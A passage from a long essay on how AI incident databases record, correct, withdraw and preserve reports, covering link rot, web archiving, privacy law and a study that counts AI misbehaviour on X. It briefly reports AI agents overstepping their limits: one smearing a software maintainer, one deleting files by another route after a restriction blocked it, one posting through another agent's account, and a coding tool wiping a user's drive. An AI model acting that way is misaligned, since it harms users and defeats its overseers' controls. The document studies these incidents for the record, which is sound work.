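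An incident editor can include the event without settling whether the operator ordered the post. If the operator did, someone used an AI agent to research and smear a stranger, which would also be an AI incident. The answer does affect the wording, since "agent attacks maintainer" and "operator uses agent to attack maintainer" blame different parties.

### How the AIID and AIM recorded the two events

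The AI Incident Database made two linked records. *Incident 1373* (2026) covers the agent's attack, with an incident date of February 11, and *Incident 1392* (2026) covers the false quotations, dated February 13. Splitting them was right because the events harmed the same person but involved different systems, deployers and kinds of harm. A single record would have made the retraction seem to apply to the attack as well.

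Some of that confusion remains on the page for Incident 1373, which has six reports: four posts by Shambaugh, The Register's story, and Ars's short retraction message. The page labels the Ars message a "post-incident response", although Ars was responding to its own misquotations and not to anything the agent did. Fisher's fuller notice is attached only to Incident 1392. Readers of Incident 1373 could therefore think the retraction casts doubt on the attack, and they have to follow the link to learn why Ars retracted the story. One sentence in the editor's notes would fix this: "Ars Technica retracted its article because of false quotations, not because the attack was in doubt."

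The title of Incident 1392 has become firmer. The cross-reference on Incident 1373 gives it as "Ars Technica Reportedly Retracted Article", while the current title states the retraction as fact. The current title still calls the text "Purportedly AI-Generated", though Fisher and Edwards both admitted that an AI tool had produced it. The editor could drop that hedge too under the AIID's own rules.

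AIM has an entry for the aftermath, OECD's *Ars Technica Fires Reporter After AI-Generated Fabricated Quotes Published*, dated March 3. Searches of AIM turned up no entry for the agent's attack. The summary mentions that Ars attributed fabricated quotes to "a real person" but omits what the article was about, so someone relying on AIM would learn about the misquotation but not the event behind it. The machine-written explanation also attributes the error to both the Claude-based tool and ChatGPT, but Edwards said the Claude-based tool hadn't worked. The AIID names only ChatGPT.

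### Margaux Blanchard's invented people

In August 2025, Wired, Business Insider and other outlets removed articles credited to a freelancer called Margaux Blanchard, after the trade publication Press Gazette reported that the author appeared to be fictitious. OECD's *Major Publications Retract AI-Generated Articles by Fake Journalist* counts at least six outlets. Wired's article, about couples who got married inside the video game *Minecraft*, quoted an officiant whom nobody could trace.

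In this case the withdrawal does cast doubt on the events reported, because the publishers withdrew the articles over invented content. The AI incident is that someone apparently used AI to sell made-up journalism, not the reported wedding in *Minecraft*, and the withdrawn articles are the main evidence for it. An editor who deleted every record with a retracted source would delete this one, even though the retractions show that the incident happened.

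Wired and Business Insider also told readers that the pieces had fallen short of their standards. Ars used almost the same phrase for an article about a real event that contained false quotations. The phrase lets a publisher avoid claims it might have to defend in court, but an incident editor can't tell from it what was wrong with the article.

The evidence for AI's role in the Blanchard case is weaker than the headlines suggest. In a later account of its mistake, Wired wrote that two detection tools had rated the article as probably human-written, but that its editors concluded otherwise from the details of the story and their correspondence with the writer. A person presumably sent the pitches and hoped to collect the fees, so AIM's description of Blanchard as an "AI-generated persona" may overstate the software's role.

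AIM lists 21 articles under this entry, three of them with the same headline from *The Guardian*. Its models classified 20 of the 21 as describing an incident. They labelled the MediaPost article "complementary information" on the grounds that it focused on the publishers' response and reported no harm. The same withdrawals can look like an incident or like the response to one, depending on how a journalist frames the story.

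### A statistic about ransomware

Ransomware is malicious software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. In April 2025, *Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race* (Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the MIT Sloan School of Management, reported that AI drove 80.83% of about 2,800 ransomware attacks in 2023 and 2024. Two of its four authors worked for Safe Security, a cybersecurity company. That September, Sivesind (2025) repeated the claim in *When Ransomware Meets AI*, on the trade site SecureWorld, and told readers that it "isn't theoretical".

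TechRadar's *Well, that is awkward* reports that security researcher Kevin Beaumont dismissed the findings as almost complete nonsense, and that Marcus Hutchins, another well-known researcher, mocked the methods. Techzine's *Report on AI-driven ransomware gave misleading picture* reports two more specific objections: the paper cited malware projects that had been inactive for years, and it was unclear how the researchers had determined that an attack involved AI. MIT Sloan then removed the paper and gave the accompanying blog post a more neutral title.

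The withdrawal leaves the true share unknown and doesn't show that it is small. Better evidence for a small share comes from the people who clean up after attacks. Pixel Envy's *MIT Sloan Quietly Shelves A.I. Ransomware Study* quotes Beaumont, who does this work, as saying that attackers mostly still get in with stolen passwords and through unpatched devices. That is good evidence against the 80% figure, though how attackers get in doesn't show whether AI wrote their code. Beaumont also wrote that generative AI ransomware "is not a thing", which goes too far, because Anthropic had reported in August 2025 that a criminal with little technical skill was using Claude to build and sell ransomware.

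No incident record should have depended on this paper. Atherton and McGregor classify an aggregate study as an issue if it reports a pattern without identifying particular events, so the AIID would at most have had to revise an issue. The greater risk is that an editor reads "80% of ransomware uses AI" and tags an ordinary attack as probably AI-assisted. After the paper's withdrawal, nothing on that record would show where the assumption came from.

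### When nobody retracts anything

Some claims are discredited, but every article about them stays online. In March 2021, prosecutors in Pennsylvania accused a woman of making deepfakes of her daughter's cheerleading rivals, including a video of a girl vaping. News organizations around the world reported the case as an early example of how deepfakes could harm ordinary people. Specialists who looked at the video doubted it was fake, and within about two months the prosecutors had stopped claiming it was. In 2022, a jury convicted the woman of harassment over messages she had sent.

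Most of the early articles had accurately reported what officials alleged, so their publishers had little reason to retract them. An editor who watched only for retraction notices and dead links would have missed the reversal, which concerned AI's part in the harassment but not the harassment itself.

Atherton and McGregor have a rule for cases where later reporting undermines a core premise, such as a "disputed deepfake determination" or a forged forensic report. They say editors should pause the intake of new reports or revise the record to show the uncertainty. Editors shouldn't keep a confident claim about AI just because an earlier source made it. If nothing supports AI involvement any longer, they may have to reclassify the record or remove it from the incident collection.

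For the Pennsylvania case, the editor could have paused when specialists first questioned the video, since more reports repeating the prosecutors' claim would have added nothing. The editor could then have changed the title from "Mother Allegedly Used Deepfakes" to one that put the dispute first. Once the prosecutors gave up the claim, the record no longer belonged among the incidents. Reclassifying it as an issue would be awkward, because an issue is a danger that hasn't yet caused harm, and the woman was harmed, though by a false belief about AI rather than by an AI system.

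The rule doesn't apply to the Ars retraction, because no core premise of the attack depended on Ars. It would apply if someone proved that a human had written the whole post by hand.

Atherton and McGregor ask editors to correct errors transparently and to add a note when they change what an incident covers. They don't assign anyone to monitor old sources, or say what visitors should see when they look up a removed incident's number. The AIID already redirects a duplicate record's retired number to the surviving one, so it could probably do something similar for withdrawn records.

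### How security and science handle withdrawn records

Software security has dealt with bad records for much longer. The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) list assigns numbers to publicly known software flaws. If a number turns out to be a duplicate or a mistake, the CVE program keeps it on the list but marks it "rejected", usually with a short reason in place of the description. Anyone who finds the number in an old report can then look it up and learn that it is no longer valid.

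The program can tag an entry as "disputed" when the parties disagree about whether something is a vulnerability at all, without having to decide who is right. In 2023, for example, an entry appeared for a bug in how curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, handled an enormous delay setting. A US government database initially scored the bug 9.8 out of 10 for severity. Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead developer, argued that it wasn't a security problem and asked the program to reject the entry. The program kept it, marked it as disputed, and added a note explaining why an attack was implausible. Stenberg was unhappy with this and had good reason to be, because many companies use automatic scanners that react to the entry's number and score but ignore the note.

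In science, the Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE) advises journals on when and how to retract papers. It treats retraction as a way to correct the literature, not as a punishment. Journals should normally keep a retracted paper available and clearly marked, and they should publish a free-to-read notice of who retracted it and why. If the evidence against a paper is serious but inconclusive, the journal can publish an "expression of concern". COPE reserves full removal for rare cases, such as when a paper defames someone, violates a person's privacy or could endanger patients.

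NISO, a US standards body for publishing and libraries, issued recommendations in 2024 on how to communicate retractions. They include putting "RETRACTED" at the start of a retracted paper's title and sending the changed status to the databases that list the paper, because many readers never visit the journal's own page.

Researchers continue to cite retracted papers, usually without mentioning the retraction. Tzu-Kun Hsiao and Jodi Schneider examined 13,252 passages in biomedical papers that cited a study after its retraction, and only 722 (5.4%) acknowledged the retraction. Schneider and colleagues also tracked citations to a clinical trial report that its journal retracted in 2008 for falsified data. Of the 112 later citing papers they could check, 107 didn't mention the retraction.

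### Should a database delete a false record?

Suppose an AIID record turns out to describe a hoax incident. The editor could delete it or keep it with a mark.

The citation figures are weak evidence that marking a record doesn't stop people from using it, because they come from a period when many websites showed retractions poorly or not at all. Many of the citing authors may never have seen a mark. It is also unclear that deleting the records would have worked better, since authors often copy references from other papers and many keep their own files.

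A stronger argument for deletion is that a withdrawn record can still harm whoever it accuses. For example, a small clinic that never had a chatbot could be the subject of a record titled "Clinic's Chatbot Allegedly Told Patient to Stop Insulin". A search engine may show that title without the word "withdrawn", which appears further down the page. Even readers who see that word may assume the report was partly true, so an accurate history of the mistake does little to help the clinic.

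Deleting a record also causes problems. Someone who looks up a record number cited in an old paper can't tell whether the event was false, the record was a duplicate or a lawyer complained. The original articles are often still online, so another volunteer may submit the hoax again and another editor may accept it. Removing errors without a trace also makes a database look more accurate than it is. VAERS removed the Incredible Hulk report this way.

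The disagreement over whether to keep or delete withdrawn reports is mainly about whether people who use the record will see that it was withdrawn. Keeping the record is clearly better if its title begins with "WITHDRAWN" and the downloadable data carry the same status, but deletion may do less harm if the only notice is at the bottom of a webpage.

The CVE approach to rejected numbers seems about right for a proven hoax. The AIID could keep the number, replace the description with a sentence saying what was wrong, and remove the names of anyone the hoax accused. The record would still need enough detail, such as the original article's web address, for people to recognize the story if it came back. A disputed record, however, should keep its full description, with the dispute noted in the title, because the allegation may turn out to be true.

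### Requests to remove a name

Some removal requests concern accurate records. A person may not want a search for their name to bring up a painful incident.

The AIID tries to prevent part of this problem when editors first write a record. Atherton and McGregor tell editors to describe harmed people by group first and to add a name only when it materially improves the record. For example, editors would describe an elderly victim in a local scam story as "elderly scam victims". Naming is more appropriate for someone who was central to the event or chose to speak publicly, such as a plaintiff or a whistleblower. The rule protects people who were harmed more than people who used the system, and a lawyer who signed a defective brief may appear by name.

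In the European Union, Article 17 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right to have their personal data erased in certain circumstances. The right covers living individuals, so a company can't use it to remove its name. Its exceptions include one for freedom of expression and information and another for archiving in the public interest, research and statistics. The archiving exception applies only where erasure would probably prevent or seriously impair the archive's purpose. Deleting every record of wrongful arrests after false face matches might meet that test, but replacing one man's name with "a Detroit resident" would not.

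A volunteer database also can't assume it counts as a public-interest archive. The GDPR's preamble describes such archives as bodies with a legal duty to acquire and preserve records, which fits a national archive much better than the AIID. Research and free expression look like safer grounds. The regulation may not apply to a US project at all, since that depends partly on whether the project offers services to people in the EU or monitors them.

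*Hurbain v. Belgium* (2023), a case before the European Court of Human Rights, concerned an accurate news report. In 1994, the newspaper *Le Soir* named a doctor who had caused a car crash that killed two people. The doctor served the sentence and later obtained legal rehabilitation, but in 2008 the newspaper put its archive online, and the doctor worried that patients would find the article. Belgian courts ordered the newspaper to replace the name with an X online. Its publisher, Patrick Hurbain, argued that this violated freedom of expression, but the European Court rejected his argument by 12 votes to 5.

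The judges started from the principle that press archives should stay intact, then looked at reasons to depart from it. They considered how long ago the events happened, whether the story still mattered to the public, whether the driver was well known, and what harm the article was doing. They also took into account that the print original was unchanged, so Belgium had required *Le Soir* to delete only a name from one version.

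In *Węgrzynowski and Smolczewski v. Poland* (2013), two lawyers who had won a defamation case over a false newspaper story wanted it removed from the newspaper's website. The European Court of Human Rights held that Poland didn't have to order the removal. It said that courts shouldn't rewrite history by removing every trace of a defamatory publication, and suggested that a note on the article about the judgment would have been desirable. The ruling doesn't protect marked records from lawsuits everywhere, but it suggests that a prominent notice is a serious alternative to deletion, at least in Europe.

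Incident 1392 could raise these questions one day. It names Edwards as a deployer of ChatGPT, which is fair in 2026 because Edwards was a senior reporter and publicly took responsibility. In 2040, the name may still matter a good deal to Edwards, but people studying how false quotations get into the news would have almost no need for it, and the AIID could replace it with "a reporter". Shambaugh, the person harmed in both incidents, has instead asked for information to be kept. After the operator came forward, Shambaugh asked GitHub not to delete the agent's account, so that a public record of the attack would remain.

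## Deleted sources and the preservation of evidence

GitHub could still delete the MJ Rathbun account, and with it some of the best evidence of the attack on Shambaugh. Most sources in an incident database can disappear the same way because someone else owns the server, and the editor learns that a page is gone only when someone tries the link.

### How sources disappear

*Pew Research on Link Rot* (DSHR's Blog, 2024) distinguishes link rot, in which an address stops working, from content drift, in which the address still works but leads to different content. Drift is harder to notice because the reader still gets a normal-looking page.

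Link rot often happens because a publisher moves to new software and breaks its old addresses. Content drift includes silent edits, where an editor rewrites a sentence without noting the change. Vice dated its changes to the drone story, but many outlets don't, and then the old wording survives only where someone copied it.

Social media posts disappear from public view when the author deletes them, makes the account private or gets suspended. A share link to a chatbot conversation can also stop working if the user deletes it or the provider drops the feature. Courts and copyright holders can force a page offline, sometimes in only one country, so an editor in Berlin may get an error message for an article that an editor in Chicago can still read.

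Sometimes a whole outlet closes, as when the online magazine Salon announced on November 5, 2026 that it would stop publishing after 31 years. The Wayback Machine, a public web archive run by the nonprofit Internet Archive, holds more than 250,000 Salon articles, according to *Salon's closure and its 250,000 articles in the Wayback Machine* (2026). At the end of November, it was unclear how long Salon's own site would stay up.

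### How much disappears

The best general measurement of how often web pages disappear is the Pew Research Center's *When Online Content Disappears* (2024). Chapekis, Bestvater and colleagues sampled just under a million pages from Common Crawl, a nonprofit that regularly copies large parts of the web, taking about 90,000 from each year between 2013 and 2023. When they tried to open the pages in October 2023, a quarter were gone, with 16% of the sample missing from sites that otherwise worked and 9% lost because the whole site had disappeared.

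The study counted a page as gone only if its domain no longer existed or the server returned one of nine error codes. A page whose content had been replaced by an apology or an advertisement still counted as available, so the true number of lost pages is probably higher.

| What researchers checked | Sample | Share gone |
|---|---|---|
| General webpages from 2013 to 2023 | About 1 million pages | 25% by October 2023 |
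| Outside links on news pages from spring 2023 | Links from 500,000 pages | 5% by autumn 2023 |
| References on English Wikipedia | Just over 1 million links | 11% in October 2023 |
| Public tweets from spring 2023 | 4.8 million tweets | 18% by mid-June 2023 |
| Addresses in the Wayback Machine's index, 1996 to 2021 | 27.3 million addresses | About 65% in 2023 |

The first four rows come from Pew, and the last comes from Old Dominion University. The Internet Archive's *Gone but Not Forgotten* (2026) describes them all.

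None of these rows gives a rate for incident reports. The 5% for news is less reassuring than it looks, because it covers links on pages that were only about half a year old. Wikipedia's references are the closest comparison, because people chose them as evidence. However, volunteers and bots repair many of Wikipedia's dead links, and as far as the AIID's published guidance shows, nobody does this systematically for its links.

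Pages seem to disappear fastest when they are young. Of the 2013 pages, 38% were gone after about ten and a half years, equivalent to a steady loss of roughly 4.5% a year. At that rate, about 11% of the 2021 pages should have been gone by October 2023, but Pew found about 20%. The Old Dominion researchers also found that most addresses stop working within their first few years, though Pew's figures could also mean that newer pages are more fragile than older ones were.

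Tweets disappear even faster. Half of those that disappeared did so within six days, so an editor who waits a week to save a post will be too late for many of them. But about 6% of the tweets in Pew's sample disappeared and later came back, for example after a suspended account was restored.

Web archives preserve some of the pages that disappear. The Internet Archive looked up 5.4 million addresses from Pew's study and found that 26% were dead, including 16% with a copy in its Wayback Machine and about 10% without one. Another 18% were still online but had no copy there, so their survival depends on their publishers.

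The Internet Archive had saved nearly 40% of the dead general pages from 2013. The 15% in the post's opening summary is a share of all the 2013 pages, including those still online. The results for recent years overstate how much the archive saves, because it now imports data from Common Crawl, where Pew got its sample. The analysis also counted every archived copy without checking what it contained.

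### Measuring the loss in an incident database

Searches turned up no published measurement of link loss for the AIID, AIM or AIAAIC. The nearest figure comes from *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026), which describes a catalog of failures by AI agents. Each of the catalog's 487 records needs a web address that the curators could fetch and a word-for-word quotation from the page. The curators set aside 52 leads because they couldn't fetch any support for them. A paywall or a block on automated visitors would have the same result as a dead link, so the 52 leads aren't a count of dead links.

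The AIID would be fairly easy to measure. eDiscovery Today's *The AI Incident Database* (2026) found 6,330 incident and issue reports there in June. At Wikipedia's rate about 700 of their addresses would be dead, and at Pew's rate for the general web about 1,600. Those figures only show the likely scale. A proper study could go like this:

1. Download one of the AIID's public snapshots, note its date, and extract each report's address, stored text, publication date and download date.
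2. Request every address on several days and from at least two countries, using Pew's list of error codes so that the results are comparable.
3. Compare the live text with the stored text. A poor match could mean an edit, a new paywall, or an error page that the server wrongly reports as a success.
4. Look for a Wayback Machine capture from around the download date, and open it.
5. Have two people check a random 400 of the results by hand, which would give a margin of error of at most about 5 percentage points.

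The age of a link should be measured from the date the article was downloaded. An article published in 2016 but submitted in 2024 must still have been online in 2024, so counting from 2016 would make old articles seem to last longer online than they do.

The most useful result would be the number of incidents with no working source. Many incidents have only one report, while an incident with ten can lose one without much harm. Chapekis and colleagues found that about 2% of Wikipedia pages with reference links had none that still worked.

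Step 3 may turn up more than step 2. *Examining persistence of European open repository infrastructure* (2026) cites research on academic theses in which 23% of references showed link rot and about half showed content drift.

### What the AIID keeps

*Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents* (McGregor, 2020) explains that the AIID has stored the text of reports from the start. If a newspaper deletes an article, its text should still be on the AIID's page, so a dead link does less damage to the AIID than to a site that stores only links.

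Atherton and McGregor's rule against changing a story's wording also covers file conversion. They call turning a webpage or PDF into clean text "a formatting transformation, not an editorial rewrite", so editors must also keep the headings and meaningful links. If a source is so badly formed that it needs drastic conversion, the editor should keep the original file when possible so that others can check the result. They don't ask editors to keep the original in ordinary cases.

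The AIID also publishes snapshots of its data that anyone can download, as Paeth and colleagues mention, and its AI Incident Database software page explains how to restore a working database from one. Readers can compare snapshots to check the AIID itself. For example, if the stored text of a report differs between the March and September snapshots, somebody changed it in between.

Plain text leaves out a lot, such as the bold type that made Google's answer about bleach and vinegar misleading. The submission form accepts one image address, and the guide lets editors fall back on a stable picture of the system or the place. Years later, a reader may not know whether the picture was part of the evidence.

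Page code can matter too, for instance if someone accuses a clinic's website of sending patients' data to an advertising company. Even a full web archive may miss this code. *PixelConfig* (2026) compared live websites with their latest Wayback Machine captures, looking for Meta's tracking code. The captures missed about 51% of the live installations in a sample of popular sites and 40% in a sample of health sites. An old capture without a tracker is therefore poor evidence that the site didn't have one.

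Text alone also can't prove that it is a faithful copy. If a publisher denies having printed a sentence, the AIID has only its editor's word that the sentence was on the page. This will almost never come up with an ordinary news story about a robotaxi. But a dispute over a deleted post or a chatbot transcript may be entirely about what was on the page, so those sources deserve a better copy.

### Capturing a page

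An archival capture is a dated copy of a page or file that people can consult after the original changes or disappears. A sound capture has five steps, illustrated here with a local newspaper's article claiming that a clinic's chatbot told a patient to stop taking insulin.

1. The editor saves the page together with its files. A tool such as ArchiveWeb.page records what the server sends while the editor browses, including images and scripts, and can export it all as a WARC file, the standard format for web archives. The editor should scroll to the bottom so that everything loads, then open the saved copy offline to see whether it works.

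2. The editor records the time, the address and the circumstances. These include any redirect, the country the editor connected from, and whether the editor was logged in. WARC files store times and addresses automatically but not who made the capture or why.

3. The editor computes a SHA-256 hash of the file. This is a string of 64 characters that a program calculates from every byte. The hash of the word "hello" begins 2cf24dba, while that of "Hello" begins 185f8db3, so changing even one letter gives a completely different result. There is no known practical way to make two different files with the same hash.

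4. The editor sends the hash to a timestamping service, which signs a statement that it received this hash at this time. The service never sees the page. In EU law, a timestamp from a provider with "qualified" status carries a presumption that its date and time are accurate. A free alternative, OpenTimestamps, anchors the hash in the Bitcoin blockchain.

5. The editor gives copies to separate custodians, for example the AIID, a university library and the Wayback Machine, which accepts pages through its Save Page Now service. Someone should log every transfer, as the Berkeley Protocol and most courts would expect.

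People tend to skimp on the last step, and a post stored by the AI Incident Database (AIID) shows why that is a bad idea. In it, a developer describes how, in February 2026, an automatically approved command deleted a website's live systems, including its database, and the snapshots as well. The site recovered about a day later because Amazon's support staff found another copy on their side.

A custodian can also run short of money. AI Incident Database's *Funding the AIID Part 1* describes a tight budget and rising hosting costs. In one November the site sent out enough data for nearly 80,000 downloads of the complete database, but that doesn't mean 80,000 people have a safe copy. Even the Internet Archive can go down, as when hackers took the Wayback Machine offline for several days in October 2024.

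All of this works best when done as the report comes in. Researchers have proposed "Robust Links", which archive a page when an author cites it and store the archived address with the link. *The Ephemeral Web and the Case for Proactive Archiving* (2026), whose author built an automatic archiver for a school's website, argues that archiving should be part of ordinary site maintenance. *Archiving URLs* describes a personal version that downloads a local copy of each page its author visits and also tries to save the page in the Internet Archive. The AIID could add something similar to its submission form, but an editor would still have to check the result, because chatbot share pages usually rely heavily on JavaScript, and the Internet Archive lists such pages among those that are hard to archive.

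### What a matching hash proves

Say the editor captured the clinic story on March 3 and got a timestamp for 10:02 that morning. In September the newspaper quietly changes "told the patient to stop taking insulin" to "discussed insulin with the patient", then denies ever printing anything else. The AIID gives its WARC file to an outside journalist, who computes its hash and finds that it matches the one in the timestamp.

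The match shows that this exact file existed by 10:02 on March 3 and that nobody has altered it since, so the AIID can't have made up the stronger wording in September to win the argument.

A matching hash doesn't show that the file came from the newspaper. The editor could have changed the sentence at 10:01, before computing the hash, and everything afterwards would still match. The secure connection to the newspaper's website doesn't help much, because it normally leaves no signature on the page that the editor could show to a third party. The best remedy is a second capture by somebody else. If the Wayback Machine saved the same sentence that morning, it would be very hard to believe the newspaper if it denied publishing it.

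The journalist should compare the sentences in those two captures, not their hashes. Advertisements and hidden session codes change with each visit, so two unaltered captures of the same page nearly always have different hashes. A mismatch between a file and its own recorded hash is more serious, although either tampering or a damaged disk could cause it.

The matching hash also doesn't show that the original page was true. The reporter may have invented the patient. The delivery-app whistleblower's Reddit post was a hoax, but if an editor had captured it seconds after it went up, the hash would still match today.

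A timestamp also gives only the latest date a file could have been created. Anyone can have an old or fake picture timestamped today.

### Can public archives change or lose a page?

A capture in a public archive is useful as corroboration only if the archive is reliable. In 2017, the security researchers Ada Lerner, Tadayoshi Kohno and Franziska Roesner showed that outsiders could change what people saw in the Wayback Machine without breaking into it. An archived page consists of many files, and some old captures lacked some of them. When a reader opened such a capture, the browser could fetch a missing script from the live web, where someone else might by then control its address. An attacker could also buy an expired domain, publish a script at the missing address and have the archive capture it. The archived script could then load inside the old page.

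The Wayback Machine now tells browsers to block most requests to the live web, which largely closes the first route. It has also added a panel that shows how far each file's date is from the page's date. An old page can still include an image or script from years later, so an editor who relies on a capture for something important should open that panel.

A more worrying case is an archive whose own operator changes the captures. Archive.today, a free service with an anonymous operator, was popular partly because it could often save paywalled articles. In early 2026 it was feuding with the blogger Jani Patokallio. According to heise online's *Hundreds of thousands of links*, Wikipedia editors found code in Archive.today's pages that used visitors' computers to flood Patokallio's blog with requests. Tom's Hardware's *Wikipedia officially blacklists all links to Archive Today* reports that Archive.today's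 maintainers had also altered captures of another person's blog post. Patokallio's name reportedly replaced someone else's, and at least one capture later went back to what looks like the original.

From February 7 to 20, English Wikipedia's editors discussed banning Archive.today, and they decided to stop using it at once. Hills reports in *Wikipedia Blacklists Archive.today, Starts Removing 695,000 Archive Links* that the decision affected about 400,000 pages. The ban covered only the English edition. In March, The Signpost (2026), Wikipedia's newspaper, quoted an editor explaining that blocking the site on every wiki would take a separate, global discussion.

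The known alterations concern one feud, and most of archive.today's captures are probably accurate, but nobody outside the site can tell which ones without another copy. An incident editor who finds a source only on archive.today should treat the capture as a lead and save better evidence while it still exists.

More and more publishers are restricting the Wayback Machine's access to their sites. Reddit announced in August 2025 that it would limit the archive's crawler to little more than Reddit's homepage, because AI companies had been taking Reddit posts from the archived copies. News publishers with similar worries followed. Sandlin (2026), in *Help save Internet Archive's Wayback Machine by signing this petition*, cites an April count by Forbes of 23 major news sites that block the crawler, and names The New York Times among the publishers doing so. In May, a Nieman Lab analysis quoted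 on Techdirt's *wayback machine* page found that more than 340 American local news sites were limiting the archive's access. Many of these sites belong to a few large chains.

Blocking the Wayback Machine's crawler prevents new captures. Some sites are excluded altogether, which also hides their old captures. Volunteers track these sites in Archiveteam's *List of websites excluded from the Wayback Machine*, which they were still revising in August 2026.

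Publishers who block the Internet Archive have a reasonable grievance, since a free archive of their articles could let AI companies avoid paying for them. Techdirt's *Blocking The Internet Archive Won't Stop AI* (2026) makes the main counterargument, that the blocks will erase the web's historical record without stopping AI. This argument is strong because a company willing to ignore a publisher's wishes can often scrape the publisher's own site, while a reader who wants to know what a newspaper printed on a certain day has few alternatives. The publisher's own archive isn't a good substitute, because the publisher can edit it. Delayed access would serve both sides better than a block. The Internet Archive could save articles now and make them public after a year or two.

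The blocks affect the kind of source that matters most for incident records. An editor with an ordinary browser can still capture a New York Times article or a Reddit post, but loses the independent second capture, which was the best protection against the charge of having altered the first. Until that changes, two custodians could each make their own capture on the day a report comes in.

### Keeping what someone deleted

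Copyright is the first obstacle to this copying. The AIID stores other people's articles in full and shows them to anyone. In the US it could argue that this is fair use because its purpose is nonprofit research, but copying whole works and offering a free substitute both count against it. No court appears to have ruled on a database like this one.

Kumar and colleagues avoid most of the risk by publishing only short excerpts. But if the source disappears, nobody can check whether the excerpt was fair to it. British law lets legal deposit libraries copy British websites without asking, but readers usually have to visit a reading room to see the copies. An incident database could make a similar compromise by showing an excerpt to everyone and keeping a full copy of the source for people who need to check the excerpt.

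Terms of service are a weaker constraint, though platforms can enforce them by cutting off access. X requires developers who collect posts through its programming interface to delete their copies of posts that users remove. In 2015 the company, then called Twitter, cut off the American version of Politwoops for republishing politicians' deleted tweets, but reversed the decision at the end of that year. Such rules also hinder measurement. Pew gave the Internet Archive its web addresses but couldn't share its tweets because of usage policies, so nobody could run the same check on how many of the missing tweets survive in an archive.

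The wishes of the person who deleted something deserve more weight than the platform's terms, but the reason for a deletion is rarely given. In Pew's sample, users had individually deleted 40% of the missing tweets. The rest were missing because the whole account had been deleted, suspended or made private, and a suspension doesn't reflect the user's wishes.

Whether a deleted source should stay in the record depends partly on who wants it removed and why. A hospital that deletes a post praising its triage tool just after the tool fails has a poor claim to have the post removed from the record, but a teenager who shares a chatbot conversation about self-harm and deletes the link the next morning has a very good one. In August 2025, 404 Media reported that more than 100,000 shared conversations with ChatGPT, Claude and other chatbots were readable in the Wayback Machine. Many of the people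 who made those links probably meant them for a friend.

The teenager's conversation may be the only evidence of what the chatbot did, and the company that runs the chatbot would benefit if the conversation disappeared. That can justify keeping a closed copy, but not leaving the conversation on a public page, because the record can describe what the chatbot wrote without revealing who received it. Even closed copies can leak, and courts can demand them, so for the most sensitive material the editor could delete the file and keep only its hash and timestamp. If the family later sued and produced its own exact copy, the hash would show that it was the same file the editor had seen.

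Snapshots make removal harder because a name that the AIID takes off its website remains in every copy people have downloaded. The research index OpenAlex partly addresses this with a running, dated log of deleted records, described on its *Snapshot* page, which people can use to update their copies. The AIID could publish a similar log, though it would have to trust people to apply it. It should also be careful about where it deposits full text. Harvard Dataverse would work well for titles, dates and hashes but badly for a deleted conversation, because under its *Preservation Policy* nobody can unpublish a dataset, and the repository withdraws one only in extreme circumstances.

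Human-rights archives have dealt with these conflicts for longer. Mnemonic, a nonprofit in Berlin, grew out of the Syrian Archive, which activists started in 2014 to save videos of the war in Syria. It now also preserves material from Yemen, Sudan and Ukraine. In 2017, YouTube's automated moderation removed large numbers of Syrian war videos as extremist content, but the activists had kept copies. Mnemonic saves posts early, because the platform or a frightened witness may remove them, and it hashes and timestamps what it collects. A video can identify the person who filmed it or the people in it, so the archive publishes only a selection and considers requests from investigators, lawyers and researchers for the rest.

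The AIID could adopt the same division without Mnemonic's staff. Most of its reports are published news articles that name nobody at risk, and these can stay as public as copyright allows. The closed store would hold only a small number of posts and transcripts. It could be kept elsewhere, perhaps at a university library, with a written rule about who may open them. Without such a rule, whichever of the two incident editors happened to read a request would decide it.

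## What errors do to incident counts

Someone who looks up a single incident can open its sources and notice a cropped screenshot or a dead link, but people who download every record to see whether AI incidents are increasing rarely check the sources. Duplicate records and records of events that never happened raise the total, while events that were never recorded lower it. If these errors change over time, the trend will be wrong as well.

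### Searching X for misbehaving AI

One unusually well-documented count comes from the April 2026 study of transcripts on X by Shaffer Shane and colleagues at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank. The UK government's AI Security Institute funded the study.

The researchers collected posts from October 12, 2025 to March 12, 2026 that contained an AI term, a word suggesting misbehavior or alarm, and either an image or a chatbot share link. The word list was deliberately broad and included "lie", "glitch", "problem" and "yikes". They then used a cheap language model to remove posts that clearly had nothing to do with the subject, instructing it to keep anything borderline. Claude Opus 4.6 read the remaining posts, including the images, and scored each post from 0 to 9.

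| Stage | What was left | Share of the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword search | 3,391,950 posts | |
| Screening by the cheap model | 183,420 posts | 5.4% |
| Score of 5 or more | 895 posts | 0.5% |
| Removal of duplicates | 698 incidents | 78% |

The study's abstract describes the 183,420 posts as transcripts, but a lenient filter had marked them only as possibly relevant, and Claude rejected about 99.5% of them.

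The score measures how strong and credible the evidence is. A 1 is an ordinary error or a user's misunderstanding, and a 2 is a claim without evidence. At 3 or 4, there is some evidence, but an innocent explanation remains plausible. A post gets a 5 if it includes a transcript or screenshot that looks like disobedience or concealment, and innocent explanations are less likely. It can get a 5 even if the evidence is partial, the behavior is minor or there are doubts about credibility. A post that scores 7 should concern a sceptical expert. No post scored 9, and the only incident with an 8 was the AI agent's attack on the Matplotlib maintainer.

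Most of the incidents involve coding tools and other agents. When a restriction stopped one agent from deleting files, it found another way to delete them. Another agent lost access to the chat service Discord and kept posting through a different agent's account. The harm was mostly minor or reversible, though a Google coding tool wiped a user's entire D: drive, including years of photographs.

### Safeguards against false reports

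Shaffer Shane and colleagues identify four ways a report could mislead them, and they give Claude instructions for each:

- Someone may have faked the transcript. Claude should reject jokes, memes, scams and promotional posts, and judge whether the evidence is plausible.
- The user may have lied or exaggerated about a real transcript. Claude should mark down posts with unclear context and behavior that the user's own prompts could explain.
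- The AI may have made an ordinary mistake. When in doubt, Claude should assume that it did.
- The behavior may come from an experiment. Claude should flag these posts so that the researchers can leave them out, though they admit the sorting is imperfect.

These instructions probably remove a lot of rubbish, but they all depend on one model's reading of the post, so a careful forger who writes a dull caption could get past them all. The researchers looked into the background of some incidents, and they suggest that users of the data who need more certainty contact the people who posted.

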